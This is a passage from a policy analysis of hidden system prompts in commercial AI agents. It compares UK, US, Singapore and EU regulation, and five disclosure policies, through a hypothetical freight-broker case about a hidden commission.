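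The FCA sets out its expectations for financial firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's summary, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if a third party supplied the system. The firm should be able to show that it understands the system's autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs. A firm that rents an agent would struggle to do this without knowing what is in the supplier's template, so it has a reason to ask for the template. The FCA also expects firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what it may do, which a credential can show without revealing the customer's prompt.

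The data regulator, the ICO, may go further. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that on 8 October the ICO warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" and opened a six-week call for evidence, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. The DRCF paper notes that the ICO's rules already require traceable logs, but those rules apply to personal data, and the lantern records contain very little.

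### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that agents are independent actors. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what should happen to the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports these remarks, along with Ferguson's view that it is too early for new laws and his comment that "audit trails tell the real story".

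Zweifel-Keegan thinks this comment creates a de facto federal standard under which companies will need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. This is a commentator's interpretation, not an FTC rule, and a company could keep all those records without keeping its system prompt. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. The broker would meet all three criteria, but a regulator would still have to find out what the instructions were.

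Two proposals come closer to addressing hidden prompts. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes a draft policy statement under which developers could breach consumer protection principles if they changed their models' outputs to comply with state laws without clearly disclosing it. The proposal concerns developers and stems from a dispute between federal and state governments, but similar reasoning might apply to a deploying organisation that hides a commission. Senator Warner's office (2026) argues in a summary of a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that a consumer agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Such a duty would apply whether the company put the bias in the prompt, the training or a tool.

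### Cybersecurity guidance, Singapore, NIST and the EU AI Act

In spring 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and allied countries published their first joint guidance on agents. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* lists opacity among the risks the guidance covers. The agencies recommend narrow permissions, close monitoring, gradual deployment and human approval for high-risk actions. These practices limit what an agent can do, whatever prompt it receives, and the customs firm could adopt all of them without the broker's cooperation.

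Singapore's government first published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that companies limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users. It also encourages companies to allocate responsibilities in their contracts with suppliers. A company that followed it would know its own agent better, but its counterparties would gain no right to read the agent's prompt.

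The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on agents' security and identity separately. In January 2026 it asked for information about securing agents, and the technology trade association CCIA (2026) was among those that replied. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on identifying agents and authorising their actions. Such standards could show who sent the filing request and with what permission, but not why the agent chose the code.

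The EU AI Act puts most of its supply-chain duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under the text adopted in 2024, a company that supplies a tool or component for such a system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, subject to the protection of trade secrets. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Makers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models.

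The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A contract that relies on these duties should therefore refer to the law in force when the agent does the work, not to a fixed date. The lantern companies would probably gain little whether or not the date moves, because arranging freight is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

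| Source | Does it reach the prompt? |
|---|---|
| UK joint statement | It applies existing rules, mostly about conduct and outcomes |
| UK consumer law | Indirectly, if the prompt makes a description misleading |
| UK financial regulation | It gives a firm reason to know its own agent's prompt, including a supplier's part |
| FTC chairman's remarks | They concern outcomes, with records of instructions as evidence |
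| Multi-country cybersecurity guidance | It concerns permissions and monitoring, whatever the prompt contains |
| Singapore's framework | It concerns a company's control of its own agents |
| NIST's identity work | It concerns who is acting and with what authority |
| EU AI Act | Providers and authorities may obtain it for high-risk systems; counterparties get no general right |

### Five policies compared

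Contracting parties, marketplace operators and legislators could choose among at least five policies on hidden prompts. Companies could publish their prompts, show them to counterparties, deposit them in escrow or publish commitments to them. A fifth policy is to disregard prompts and hold companies liable only for outcomes.

| Policy | Evidence gained | Cost | Risk of exploitation | Effect on small firms |
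|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish prompts | Anyone can look for a harmful instruction | Little to publish; possibly a large commercial loss | High: opponents learn price limits and fraud checks | They can study large firms' prompts but lose their own methods |
| Disclose to counterparties | The affected company can object before the work starts | Reading time, repeated after each change | High in bargaining, lower in advice | Stronger partners may demand disclosure and refuse it themselves |
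| Escrow | An independent copy of the deposited text | Fees and regular deposits | Low, unless somebody breaks into the store | Fees weigh more on firms with few jobs |
| Commitments | Proof that a text has not changed since a given date | Almost nothing once the software exists | Very low | Small, if suppliers build it in |
| Liability for outcomes alone | None before a dispute | Falls after harm, as damages and legal fees | None | They may be unable to afford either a lawsuit or a large award |

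Publishing prompts reaches the most people but has the worst side effects, because it reveals every buyer's price limit. Disclosing them only to counterparties limits the audience but gives those counterparties a lot to read. If a customs firm had 150 trade clients and each sent one new version of its prompt a month, the firm's staff would receive 1,800 prompts a year, and a clerk who skimmed them could easily miss the line about low duty.

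Liability for outcomes is attractive because it leaves companies free to choose their own precautions, and it works tolerably well for the fine, which the customs authority brought to everyone's attention. It works badly for the commission. Suppose the broker gains *G* from a hidden practice, a client discovers it with probability *q*, and the broker then has to pay *L*. On money alone, the practice is worthwhile unless

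*qL* > *G*

The broker earns £3,000 a year in commission on the retailer's 20 containers. With a one in ten chance of discovery, it will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than £30,000 when caught. A court order to hand over the commission would take just £3,000. Legal fees and lost clients would add to that loss, but the retailer may decide that £2,000 in overpayments is not worth a lawsuit. A duty to disclose payments works differently, because a client that knows about the commission can act without suing.

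Commitments are cheap enough to use routinely, and escrow may be worth its fee when an error could be expensive. A start-up or sole trader would find it easier to answer a short standard question about commissions than to meet a duty to prepare and explain a whole prompt.

### Opacity or disclosure

Companies have always traded without seeing each other's internal instructions, relying instead on promises, inspections and the threat of legal claims. Defenders of opacity can argue that AI agents need nothing more. Much of what Reid and colleagues propose for federated systems fits this view. They treat opacity between organisations as a risk factor where the companies have no shared infrastructure for attribution, oversight or evaluation. This suggests that such infrastructure could reduce much of the risk without making every agent fully inspectable. One of their controls would, for example,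 let an agent prove that it has sufficient funds without revealing the account balance. The broker could similarly certify that no carrier's payment affects its bookings.

Some safeguards also depend on secrecy. Reid and colleagues describe automatic cut-offs that slow or stop agents when they use too much of a shared resource, and they advise keeping the triggers hidden so that agents cannot work around them. A rule that exposed every instruction would weaken such controls. It might also lead companies to move their preferences out of the prompt. A broker that had to publish its prompt could build its preference for commission into its model's training or its search tool, where it would be harder to find.

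The comparison with human staff has limits, though. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can start many agents from one specification, so a single flaw appears in all of them, and that the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter an agent. Investigators also lose a source of evidence. A clerk can later testify that a manager told them to favour certain carriers, but if the manager writes that instruction in an agent's prompt and then deletes it, nobody else may have known about it.

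The CMA says suppliers of agents will also "always have far more information" than their customers about how the product works. Certified answers reduce that imbalance only for the questions that customers think to ask. The retailer could have asked about commissions before it signed, because conflicts of interest are a familiar problem in freight. It is unlikely to have thought to ask whether the broker's agent had a rule for products with two possible customs codes. To find an instruction like that after the fine, the retailer would need an inspector who can read the whole prompt and a requirement that the broker keep it.
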